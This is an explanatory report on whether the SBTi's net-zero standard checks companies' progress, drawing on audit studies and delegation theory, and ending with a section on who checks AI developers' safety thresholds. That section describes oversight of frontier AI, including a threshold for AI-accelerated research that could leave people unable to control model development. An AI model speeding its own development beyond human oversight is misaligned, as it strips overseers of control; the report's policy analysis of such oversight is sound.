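| Spot checks | NewClimate Institute | Absent from the final description of the assurance model |
| Renewal every two years | NewClimate Institute | Every five years |
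| Ten-year targets alongside five-year ones | NewClimate Institute | Not required |

The reviewers had the most success with proposals on what companies must publish, and less with proposals that the SBTi examine companies more often or publicly label failures.

### Reactions to the final standard

In their June 2026 briefing for NewClimate, Hans and Mooldijk called V2.0 a mature framework that covers the main elements of credible target setting. They also welcomed the progress checks, writing that the SBTi was expanding its role "for the first time" from validating targets to verifying companies' progress in meeting them.

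The SBTi itself claims less, since it says it does not independently verify what companies submit. NewClimate's description fit the second draft somewhat better, because that draft still used the word "performance" and included spot checks. Someone who knew V2.0 only from the briefing might think the SBTi now confirms companies' emissions cuts.

Hans and Mooldijk mainly criticized V2.0 for giving companies too much choice in how they set targets. They feared that approval would not distinguish ambitious companies from those that do the minimum, and that the SBTi would become better at recruiting companies than at identifying leaders. They suggested a separate "Gold" validation for the best companies.

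Hans (2026) repeated this view in July in *The new SBTi Net Zero Standard raises the floor*, an article for Net Zero Tracker, a project that follows net-zero pledges. The article is not an independent second opinion, because NewClimate is one of the project's four partners, and Hans co-leads the Monitor and has served on an SBTi expert group on scope 3 since 2025. Hans welcomed the shift from pledges to action, and wrote that the system had too often "rewarded headline ambition without sufficiently scrutinising delivery".

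The complaint about choice also applies to delivery, because companies can meet very different kinds of target. Suppose one furniture maker promises to cut its scope 3 emissions by 20%, and another promises that 60% of its suppliers will set climate targets. If both succeed, a dashboard that showed only the percentage achieved would list both at 100%, even though the second company's suppliers may not have cut any emissions yet.

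Hans did not discuss the minimum progress criteria in either piece. These criteria, which are still unpublished, will determine whether a company that misses its target by a wide margin can set another.

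## Does outside checking change what companies do?

The SBTi's critics want outsiders to check companies' results. Studies of other schemes suggest that such checks can change what companies do, but hiring an auditor is not enough. A voluntary code in the US chemical industry did not measurably reduce its members' pollution, either before or after it required outside audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, factories polluted less once their auditors no longer depended on them for work. An audit seems to matter most when the auditor can report bad news without losing work and an authority acts on it.

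### A voluntary code without outside checks

The main trade association of the US chemical industry, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed, partly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every association member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

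The pollution code required companies to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment of its progress, signed by its chief executive. Responsible Care was looser than the SBTi's scheme because nobody outside the company judged whether its targets were strict enough.

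King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and calculated what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. They could then see whether a company was dirtier than its peers and how quickly that was changing.

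The companies that joined the code tended to be dirtier than their peers, and they then improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. But that method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and so few did that it could have missed a real effect. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Anyone who looked only at members' totals could have mistaken this general decline for a success of the code.

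Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that join and those that don't. One of their methods used the characteristics of a company's other plants, which they illustrated in an earlier draft with Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing there had changed. Researchers could then attribute a later change in Louisiana to membership, as long as Dow didn't copy cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

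Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of normal progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to plant size, found an increase of 7–9% in some versions of the analysis and no clear change in others. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

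King and Lenox suggest that a code might make things worse if customers and campaigners can't tell its members apart. A dirty company can then join for the reputation and put less effort into improving, because membership has removed some of the pressure to do so.

### What happened when the code required audits

Responsible Care became stricter in 2005, when it began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* presents these audits as confirmation that companies have carried out the programme's requirements. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

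Later studies are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

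These results do not prove that the audits had no effect, but they make a large one unlikely. One likely reason is that certification did not set a level of performance. It required only that a company have a system for setting, assessing and meeting environmental goals, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained in an early draft of the emissions study. An auditor could confirm that a plant had a procedure for reducing solvent leaks, but had no limit to compare the leaks with. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left the auditors less to add.

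V2.0's assurance rule is better aimed in this respect, because the practitioner examines the emissions figures themselves.

### A more favourable result for ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems. Companies can declare that they follow it, but certification requires an outside audit, with further audits every year. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined whether certified plants obeyed the law more often. Their sample contained 3,709 US facilities subject to air pollution rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance.

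The average facility was out of compliance for 11.4% of the time. After accounting for each facility's earlier record and for the kinds of facility that seek certification, the researchers estimated that certification reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points:

reduction over two years = 0.077 × 24 months ≈ 1.8 months

This is a large effect for a standard that doesn't require better legal compliance and has no clear way to punish members who break its rules. Potoski and Prakash suggest, without direct evidence, that the audits deter deliberate violations and the management system helps plants notice accidental ones. Certified plants had both the system and the audit, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

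Responsible Care offers a cleaner test of auditing, because its members already had a code before they had to be audited. The two sets of results can both be right, since they measure different things. A plant can file its permits on time and run the required filters while emitting as much as before. According to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues, some researchers found that plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than others did, while another group found no link between certification and cuts.

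### A trial of who pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules.

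| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements to monitor the auditor | None | A random 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |

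Engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit and without warning. Near the end of the trial, they also measured a sample of plants under the usual system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

The old reports greatly understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants in the sample exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements, because the usual fee was lower than the cost of doing the work.

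The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors signing up for the trial.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because of less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

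Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. This is partly because an honest report was much more likely to lead to penalties for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

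Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when their pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. Random assignment alone might have achieved little, since an auditor whose fee didn't cover the work could still have invented the readings.

### What this means for assurance that companies buy

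Under V2.0, a large company chooses and pays the practitioner who assures its results, as the plants in Gujarat did under the usual system. Suppose the bottle maker's limit is 58,000 tonnes and its records support a figure of 59,500. A practitioner who insists on 59,500 might lose the client to one who accepts a lower estimate for a single site.

Gujarat's usual system already had safeguards against this. Audit teams needed qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still misreported on a large scale. Similar rules for climate assurance may therefore do little unless someone regularly repeats part of the work.

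The rate of false reporting among pollution auditors probably doesn't apply to firms that check corporate emissions. A large accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution auditor, and gas bills are harder to fake than chimney readings. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with a few large auditors, but they point out that US credit rating agencies produced unreliable ratings even though their market was very concentrated.

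The SBTi could adopt the random repeat checks without taking over all assurance. If all 12,162 companies on its register that autumn moved to five-year targets with evenly spread end dates, about 2,430 would finish each year. Repeating 20% of the assessments would mean about 490 checks a year. The SBTi could start with the largest emitters, whose errors matter most.

It could also look for the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. If hundreds of companies reported 100–102% of their promised cut and hardly any reported 97–99%, the results just above the target should be checked more closely. The pattern would not prove that anyone had lied, because a company can legally buy just enough certificates to reach its target.

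### Checks with legal force

Someone also has to act on an accurate report. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of US nuclear operators that inspects its members' plants. The institute has twice shared its assessment of a member with the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The chemical association had not expelled any member for breaking its code.

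The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and large ships, attaches a legal obligation to verified emissions. Each year, the operator of a covered plant must report its emissions by 31 March, with an accredited verifier's opinion at the level of reasonable assurance. By 30 September it must surrender one allowance, a tradable permit, for every tonne. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, but a national body supervises the verifier's work. If the operator doesn't submit a satisfactory report, the authorities can estimate the emissions themselves.

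An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. If the bottle maker's furnaces emitted 54,000 tonnes and it surrendered only 50,000 allowances, the penalty before that adjustment would be:

penalty = 4,000 × €100 = €400,000

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, authorities publish the names of companies that fail to surrender enough allowances, but they do not check whether a company has met its own climate target. The system limits the total emissions of all participants, and any one company can emit more if it buys more allowances. It is useful for checking corporate targets because it produces public, verified emissions figures for individual plants. The SBTi could compare these with part of a European manufacturer's scope 1 report at little cost.

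Under Directive 2024/825, an EU consumer protection law, a company that advertises its future environmental performance to consumers needs a detailed and realistic public plan, with measurable targets, deadlines and the resources to carry it out. An independent expert must verify the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. According to the law's introductory text, the expert should have no conflict of interest and be able to monitor the company's progress.

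Suppose the furniture maker tells shoppers in France that it will cut its emissions by 46.2% by 2030. SBTi approval under the old rules would not be enough to support that claim, because it involved neither a plan nor later checks on progress.

Member states had to apply the new rules from 27 September 2026. National authorities and courts enforce them, and after little more than two months it is too early to judge how strictly they will do so. For violations that affect consumers in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's yearly turnover in those countries.

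The directive punishes companies for misleading consumers, not for missing their targets, so a company that falls behind can reduce its legal risk by no longer advertising its target. The law also does not cover statements made only to investors or require companies to make any promise. Some companies may therefore say less about their targets, which would add to the many missed targets that already go unmentioned.

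### Costs, and the limits of the comparison

Potoski and Prakash estimate that setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited initially costs $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Most of that probably pays for the system rather than the audit. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because they depend on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

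Checking a multinational's emissions would cost far more than checking those of one textile mill, especially for scope 3. A verifier could save money by checking only scopes 1 and 2 and a few large suppliers, but for many companies this would miss most of their emissions.

The plants in Gujarat also faced a fixed legal limit that applied every day, whereas a climate target for 2030 has only one final result. Before then, a verifier can confirm the bottle maker's emissions so far but can only forecast whether its planned electric furnace will arrive on time. The independent expert under Directive 2024/825 faces the same difficulty in deciding whether a plan is realistic.

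The law required audits of the Gujarat plants, although about 30% of them did not submit a report in a given year. A company with an SBTi target can withdraw, as Air New Zealand did. If stricter checks drove out the companies most likely to fail, the remaining members would look better on average even if no company had cut its emissions further. To find out whether the checks worked, researchers would have to keep tracking the companies that left.

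## Does judging a target without checking adherence count as delegation?

A company that applies to the SBTi lets an outsider decide whether its target is strict enough. Political scientists call this "delegation", and by a standard definition the SBTi held delegated authority even under its old rules. But under those rules, companies still judged for themselves whether they met their targets. V2.0 gives the SBTi a limited role in judging that too.

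### How political scientists grade delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements along three dimensions, each a matter of degree. Obligation means that a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision means that the rules clearly define what the parties must do. Delegation means that third parties have the power to implement the rules, interpret them and settle disputes, and in some cases to add new rules.

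An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives outsiders almost no authority. The furniture maker's SBTi target is very precise, at 46.2% by 2030, but it is voluntary. The closest match among Abbott and colleagues' examples is Agenda 21, a detailed 1992 United Nations plan that bound nobody and relied on fairly weak agencies. They observe that commitments with little legal force almost never come with court-like powers, and the SBTi fits this pattern because it has nothing like a court.

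They grade delegation on two scales, each listed from most authority to least. The scales are separate, so entries in the same row are not equivalent.

| Dispute resolution | Rule-making and implementation |
|---|---|
| Courts with general jurisdiction, binding decisions and direct access for private parties | Binding regulations, centralized enforcement |
| Courts with limited or consensual powers | Binding regulations that need consent or allow an opt-out |
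| Binding arbitration | Binding internal policies, approval of sanctions that members impose themselves |
| Non-binding arbitration | Coordination standards |
| Conciliation and mediation | Draft conventions, monitoring with publicity |
| Institutionalized bargaining | Recommendations, confidential monitoring |
| Pure political bargaining | Normative statements |
| – | A forum for negotiations |

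On the right-hand scale, monitoring ranks fifth of eight steps from the top if the monitor publishes its findings and sixth if it keeps them confidential. Coordination standards, which are rules that parties follow because they expect others to, rank fourth. So a body that wrote such standards but never checked anyone's conduct would rank above one that only monitored.

But the right-hand column combines rule-making with implementation, so a single position on the scale would hide how differently the SBTi ranks on each. It would rank fairly high on rule-making, because no company can get approval without meeting its criteria, but near the bottom on implementation, because under the old rules it did not monitor companies' results.

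### The SBTi's authority, function by function

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, list eight types of authority that states can delegate, including regulation, adjudication, and monitoring and enforcement. They warn that a theory about one type may not hold for another. Some monitors may only collect and distribute information, while others may declare that a state has broken its commitment.

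Corporate commitments call for a slightly different list, which borrows from both papers but appears in neither. An outsider can have authority to:

- write the rule
- judge whether a commitment meets the rule
- monitor conduct
- settle disputes about whether a company kept its commitment
- impose consequences if it did not.

Judging the commitment is a separate function here because companies write their own targets. In many treaties, the rule is the commitment. A state that ratified the test ban, for example, promised exactly what the treaty said, so nobody had to compare its promise with a minimum. The nearest equivalent in Bradley and Kelley is the United Nations Security Council's power to authorize a state's use of force. They count this as delegated authority even for the permanent members, who can veto a decision.

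In the next table, a function scores 2 if the SBTi or its validators hold it, 1 if they hold part of it, and 0 if the company keeps it or nobody performs it. The scores are judgements, not published ratings, and another assessor could reasonably score one or two of the functions a point higher or lower.

| Function | Old rules | V2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | 2: the SBTi sets the minimum, and no company can lower its own | 2: the same, though companies can choose among more methods |
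| Judging the commitment | 2: SBTi Services can refuse a target | 2: a recognized validation body can refuse a target, and judges a new one every five years |
| Monitoring conduct | 0: companies publish their own figures, and the five-year review ignores progress | 1: a validation body reviews the company's own assessment but does not verify the data |
| Settling disputes | 0: no outside forum decides whether a company met its target | 0: the assurance model does not describe one |
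| Imposing consequences | 0: public labels show lapsed targets, not missed ones | 1: the SBTi can refuse the next target, but has not said how much progress is enough |
| Total out of 10 | 4 | 6 |

Companies can still influence the rule, despite the 2 for writing it. In March 2025 the SBTi proposed that companies commit publicly to net zero by 2050 before it would validate their targets. The SBTi reported that 86% of respondents to the second consultation supported public disclosure of net-zero ambitions, but 30% noted that public scrutiny could put companies off. Lawyers also warned that companies without a solid plan might face greenwashing claims. The final standard requires approval from the company's highest governing body instead of a public commitment. Companies can collectively soften a rule, but no company can exempt itself. Bradley and Kelley treat a body's independence separately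 from the type of authority it holds.

The old rules score 0 for monitoring because the company controlled the evidence. Latham & Watkins' *SBTi publishes second consultation draft of Corporate Net-Zero Standard* explains that these rules did not require outside assurance or a transition plan. V2.0 requires a plan, but the validator does not judge whether it would work. SBTi's *Preliminary Minimum Evidence Required for Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) tells companies to notify SBTi Services when they publish how they drew their organizational boundary. This lets a validator confirm that they published it on time, but it does not monitor their emissions.

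In V2.0's favor, the End-of-cycle Assessment covers some conduct as well as paperwork. For example, the furniture maker might want credit for supporting low-carbon steel production elsewhere in the industry instead of buying such steel for its own sofa frames. Under the SBTi's criteria, it would have to show that technology, infrastructure, regulation or supply had prevented it from acting closer to its own supply chain. Neither cost alone nor the company's preference is an acceptable reason. A validator can therefore reject an excuse, though it would be relying on documents the company supplied.

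The 0 for settling disputes would be unusual for a treaty. Koremenos, who analysed agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, found that almost half delegate something and that dispute resolution is the function they delegate most often. The SBTi has had ways of resolving disagreements, but they concern approval. Under its 2019 protocol, a Steering Committee with one member from each of the four partner organizations had the final say on any target the reviewers could not agree on. A complaints procedure covers the conduct of SBTi staff and others who work on its behalf.

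An ordinary appeal would not change this assessment. Bureau Veritas' *Complaints and Appeals* quotes the international definition, under which an appeal asks a checking body to reconsider its own decision. If the bottle maker appealed against a refusal, SBTi Services would be both a party to the dispute and its judge. If a campaign group believed that the bottle maker had missed its target and the company denied it, an appeal against the original approval would not settle their disagreement.

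The 1 for consequences is the least certain score. Abbott and colleagues count the power to deny benefits, such as technical assistance or the right to take part, as a form of enforcement. Refusing to validate a company's next target is a sanction of this kind. But Abbott and colleagues add that such a sanction presupposes the power to interpret the rules and judge conduct, and the SBTi has not yet published the minimum progress criteria it would need to make that judgement. Strict criteria could justify a 2.

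### Has the company given up control?

One answer is that approval alone is delegation, because the company no longer decides what counts as enough. The furniture maker might prefer a 40% cut, but the SBTi would refuse it. For Bradley and Kelley, a body can hold delegated authority even if its decisions are not binding, as long as somebody granted that authority. A company that applies to the SBTi accepts that its target may be refused, whereas NewClimate Institute can rate a company without its permission. By this test the SBTi has delegated authority and NewClimate has none, although NewClimate tries harder to find out what companies have done.

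Companies' freedom to choose among methods weakens this answer somewhat. NewClimate (2026) notes that even a longer-term net-zero target, previously mandatory, is now optional. If one of the options is easy enough, a company can regain some control over what counts as sufficient by choosing it, though it still can't write its own option.

A more serious objection is that the SBTi controls only the number in the promise. If the furniture maker promises a 46.2% cut and achieves 15%, the SBTi has influenced the promise, but the company has determined the actual cut. Someone defending the SBTi might reply that Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can ask whether delegation improves it. But they leave out only whether parties comply. Their scale still includes an outsider's authority to monitor the parties, so the absence of that authority lowers the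 score.

The opposite answer is that approval without checks is not delegation, because it leaves the company to judge its own conduct. Abbott and colleagues describe a similar problem among states, which usually interpret vague rules for themselves where courts and agencies are scarce. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a clause the researchers call "self-judging". The European Convention on Human Rights also lets states depart from some of its rules in an emergency, but outside bodies supervise those exceptions.

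The best-efforts principle in V2.0 resembles a supervised exception if a validator can reject the furniture maker's explanation for missing its target. But if the validator must accept any explanation that contains the required headings, the company is judging itself.

Best efforts also make an outside judge more necessary. Abbott and colleagues distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit, from general standards, such as a ban on reckless driving. A speed limit settles in advance what is forbidden, but someone has to decide afterwards whether a particular driver was reckless. A 46.2% cut is a precise rule that anyone with reliable figures can check by subtraction, while "best efforts" is a general standard that someone has to interpret. A company that promised only best efforts, with no outsider to judge them, would have more freedom than one that promised a number nobody checked.

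Even so, the SBTi had some delegated authority under the old rules. Bradley and Kelley's examples include the International Accounting Standards Board, a privately funded body whose financial reporting standards the European Union requires its members to follow. The board has real authority even though it only writes the standards and leaves it to others to audit companies' accounts. Nobody had the auditors' role for SBTi targets, which was a serious gap in the scheme, but the SBTi still exercised authority when it refused a target.

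The third answer, that delegation is partial and needs a separate score for each function, fits the SBTi best. It accounts for companies giving up control over the minimum standard for targets while still judging their own results. Its weakness is that people tend to add the separate scores together.

### Two schemes with the same total

The SBTi's old rules score 4 out of 10. An imaginary scheme, the "audited pledge", would get the same total by delegating the opposite functions. Each company sets its own target without anyone's approval. Inspectors that the company doesn't choose or pay read its meters and fuel bills, and it pays a fixed penalty for every tonne above its limit. Suppose the furniture maker promises a cut of only 5% under this scheme.

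| | SBTi, old rules | Audited pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | 2 | 0 |
| Judging the commitment | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring conduct | 0 | 2 |
| Settling disputes | 0 | 0 |
| Imposing consequences | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |
| Furniture maker's limit for 2030 | 53,800 tonnes | 95,000 tonnes |
| Emissions that lead to a penalty | None | Anything above 95,000 tonnes |

If the company intends to emit 85,000 tonnes in 2030, it can do so under either scheme. Under the SBTi's old rules, it misses a demanding target without penalty. Under the audited pledge, it beats an easy target and can advertise an independently confirmed success. The equal totals don't show that the company kept control of its conduct under the first scheme and of its promise under the second.

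Adding also assumes that strength in one function can make up for weakness in another. Here the functions depend on one another, because a strict rule constrains conduct through the scheme only if someone checks and responds to the results. Multiplying the two halves, and leaving aside disputes, where every scheme here scores 0, reflects this better:

old rules = (2 + 2) × (0 + 0) = 0

audited pledge = (0 + 0) × (2 + 2) = 0

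V2.0 = (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 8, out of a possible 16

Multiplying the scores is too harsh, though, because approval might change conduct without any outside check if managers feel bound by a public promise. It also makes rough judgements look more precise than they are. But it does show that the two points V2.0 gains matter more than a rise from 4 to 6 suggests, because both are in functions where the SBTi previously had no authority. The five separate scores are more informative than either total.

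### A strict audit of a weak promise

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme moved towards the audited pledge in 2005, when it brought in outside auditors but set no level of performance for them to check. Such an audit delegates the judgment of whether a company has kept its pledge. If the furniture maker emitted 96,000 tonnes, the inspectors could report a breach and the company could not overrule them, but the company decided beforehand what would count as a breach.

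It might also change that decision later. If the company expected to emit 97,000 tonnes, it could cut its pledge from 5% to 3% just before the deadline and pass. To prevent this, someone outside the company would have to approve changes to the pledge, which would hand over part of the second function, judging the commitment. V2.0 has a similar rule, which requires a company to submit a revised target for validation and publish its reasons if a merger or other significant change means that its target no longer conforms to the standard.

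Outsiders can more easily supply the missing part for the audited pledge than for approval without checks. If the inspectors publish a reliable figure of 94,000 tonnes, a journalist can use the SBTi's public yearly rate to calculate that its minimum implies 53,800 tonnes, and conclude that the company did far too little. A journalist who knows only that the SBTi approved a 46.2% cut cannot work out what the company emitted. The audited pledge loses this advantage if the inspectors report only that the company passed.

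### How auditors separate design from operation

Auditors of data security deal with a similar problem by issuing two types of report. A company that stores other firms' data often gives its customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses its controls, such as the rules on who can log in. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls are well designed, and a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked. According to Wolters Kluwer (2022), a Type 1 report applies to a single date, whereas a Type 2 report covers a period, usually 6 to 12 months.

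The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an auditor who, for a Type 2 report, takes a sample of employees who have left and checks that the company revoked their access. Suppose 200 people left during the year, and 3 of the 25 sampled could still log in a month later. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might have found nothing wrong, because the company had a sensible procedure and had set it up properly.

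SBTi approval resembles a Type 1 report, and the old five-year review resembled a second Type 1 report rather than a Type 2. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* explains that a Type 1 auditor examines whether controls have been implemented as well as how they are designed, so Type 1 goes further than SBTi approval in requiring that the control exist. For the furniture maker, the equivalent might be a signed order for electric kilns. The SBTi's reviewer used to have only a target and an emissions inventory, and under V2.0 also has a plan.

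The End-of-cycle Assessment is closer to Type 2 because it looks back over a period. The validator does not test samples itself, but the practitioner a large company hires may do so, mainly to check the figures behind the progress calculation. A SOC 2 auditor tests whether a control operated throughout the period, whereas meeting a climate target depends mainly on emissions in its final year.

The auditors' system also guards against the weakness of the audited pledge, because a Type 2 report covers the design of controls as well as their operation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* explains that a badly designed control will not achieve its objective even if staff operate it properly. If a company's rule let former employees keep their access for 90 days, following it perfectly would still leave the data exposed.

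Labels also matter because a customer who knows whether a supplier's report is Type 1 or Type 2 knows what kind of evidence to expect. SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026) says that the Claims Policy under V2.0 is to set conditions for claims about validated targets and for claims about progress. If companies have to keep the two visibly separate, customers will be able to tell whether a claim refers to a target that was approved or to progress that was reviewed.

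## Who checks whether AI developers keep to their safety thresholds?

AI developers mostly check themselves. They write their own safety thresholds, and no outside body approves these in advance the way the SBTi approves climate targets. New laws in Europe and the United States make it riskier for a developer to ignore what it has published, but they leave most of the routine checking to the developer. In autumn 2026, an outside reviewer, the nonprofit METR, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR examined whether the company had reached a threshold, but not whether the threshold was strict enough or whether the company did what it must do after reaching one.

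### What a safety threshold requires

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply when its models reach certain levels of capability or risk. A safety threshold is the level at which the framework requires the developer to act. For example, a developer might promise to tighten its security once a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published a framework by May 2025.

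Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave people unable to follow or control the development of new models. The company reaches this threshold if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings the progress "one would see in two years at baseline".

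*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for the second route. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

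The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on a broad test of capability, and 12 points a year in their best sustained stretch. They now gain 19:

compared with the usual pace = 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9

compared with the fastest earlier pace = 19 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6

The developer would then have to judge how much of the increase came from AI, so two careful people with the same figures could disagree about whether the developer had doubled its pace.

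### Who judges the threshold, and who checks what the developer does

Under a voluntary framework, the developer writes the threshold, decides when a model has reached it, and can change it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company reviews such reports. Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025, Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks, and OpenAI had promised outside audits of its security controls.

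The European Commission published the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework that defines levels of risk and explains how they decide which risks are acceptable. At least once a year, they must assess both whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. The companies do both assessments themselves, but the Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted framework. The EU's AI Act, whose duties are binding whether or not a company signs the Code, also lets the Commission demand documents, have independent experts test a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

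California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify models that could cause a catastrophe. The law doesn't set those thresholds or give anyone the job of approving them, so a developer can set weak ones without breaking the law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These rules apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

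California's SB 53 may also not cover some thresholds. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer that does this can put its more demanding commitments in a document that the law doesn't require it to follow, although the law still prohibits it from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks.

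New York's RAISE Act follows the same model after amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models. A regulator with that power could stop a model even if it had met a developer's lax threshold. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and only one Republican had backed the draft by early December.

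| Arrangement | Who judges whether thresholds are adequate | Who checks adherence | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | The developer | The developer, and any reviewer it admits | In use, voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer; the AI Office can challenge its judgement | The developer; the Commission can investigate | In use; the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
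| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer; the attorney general can sue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, under a state oversight office; the attorney general can sue | Signed and amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act | A federal regulator, through its power to block models | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

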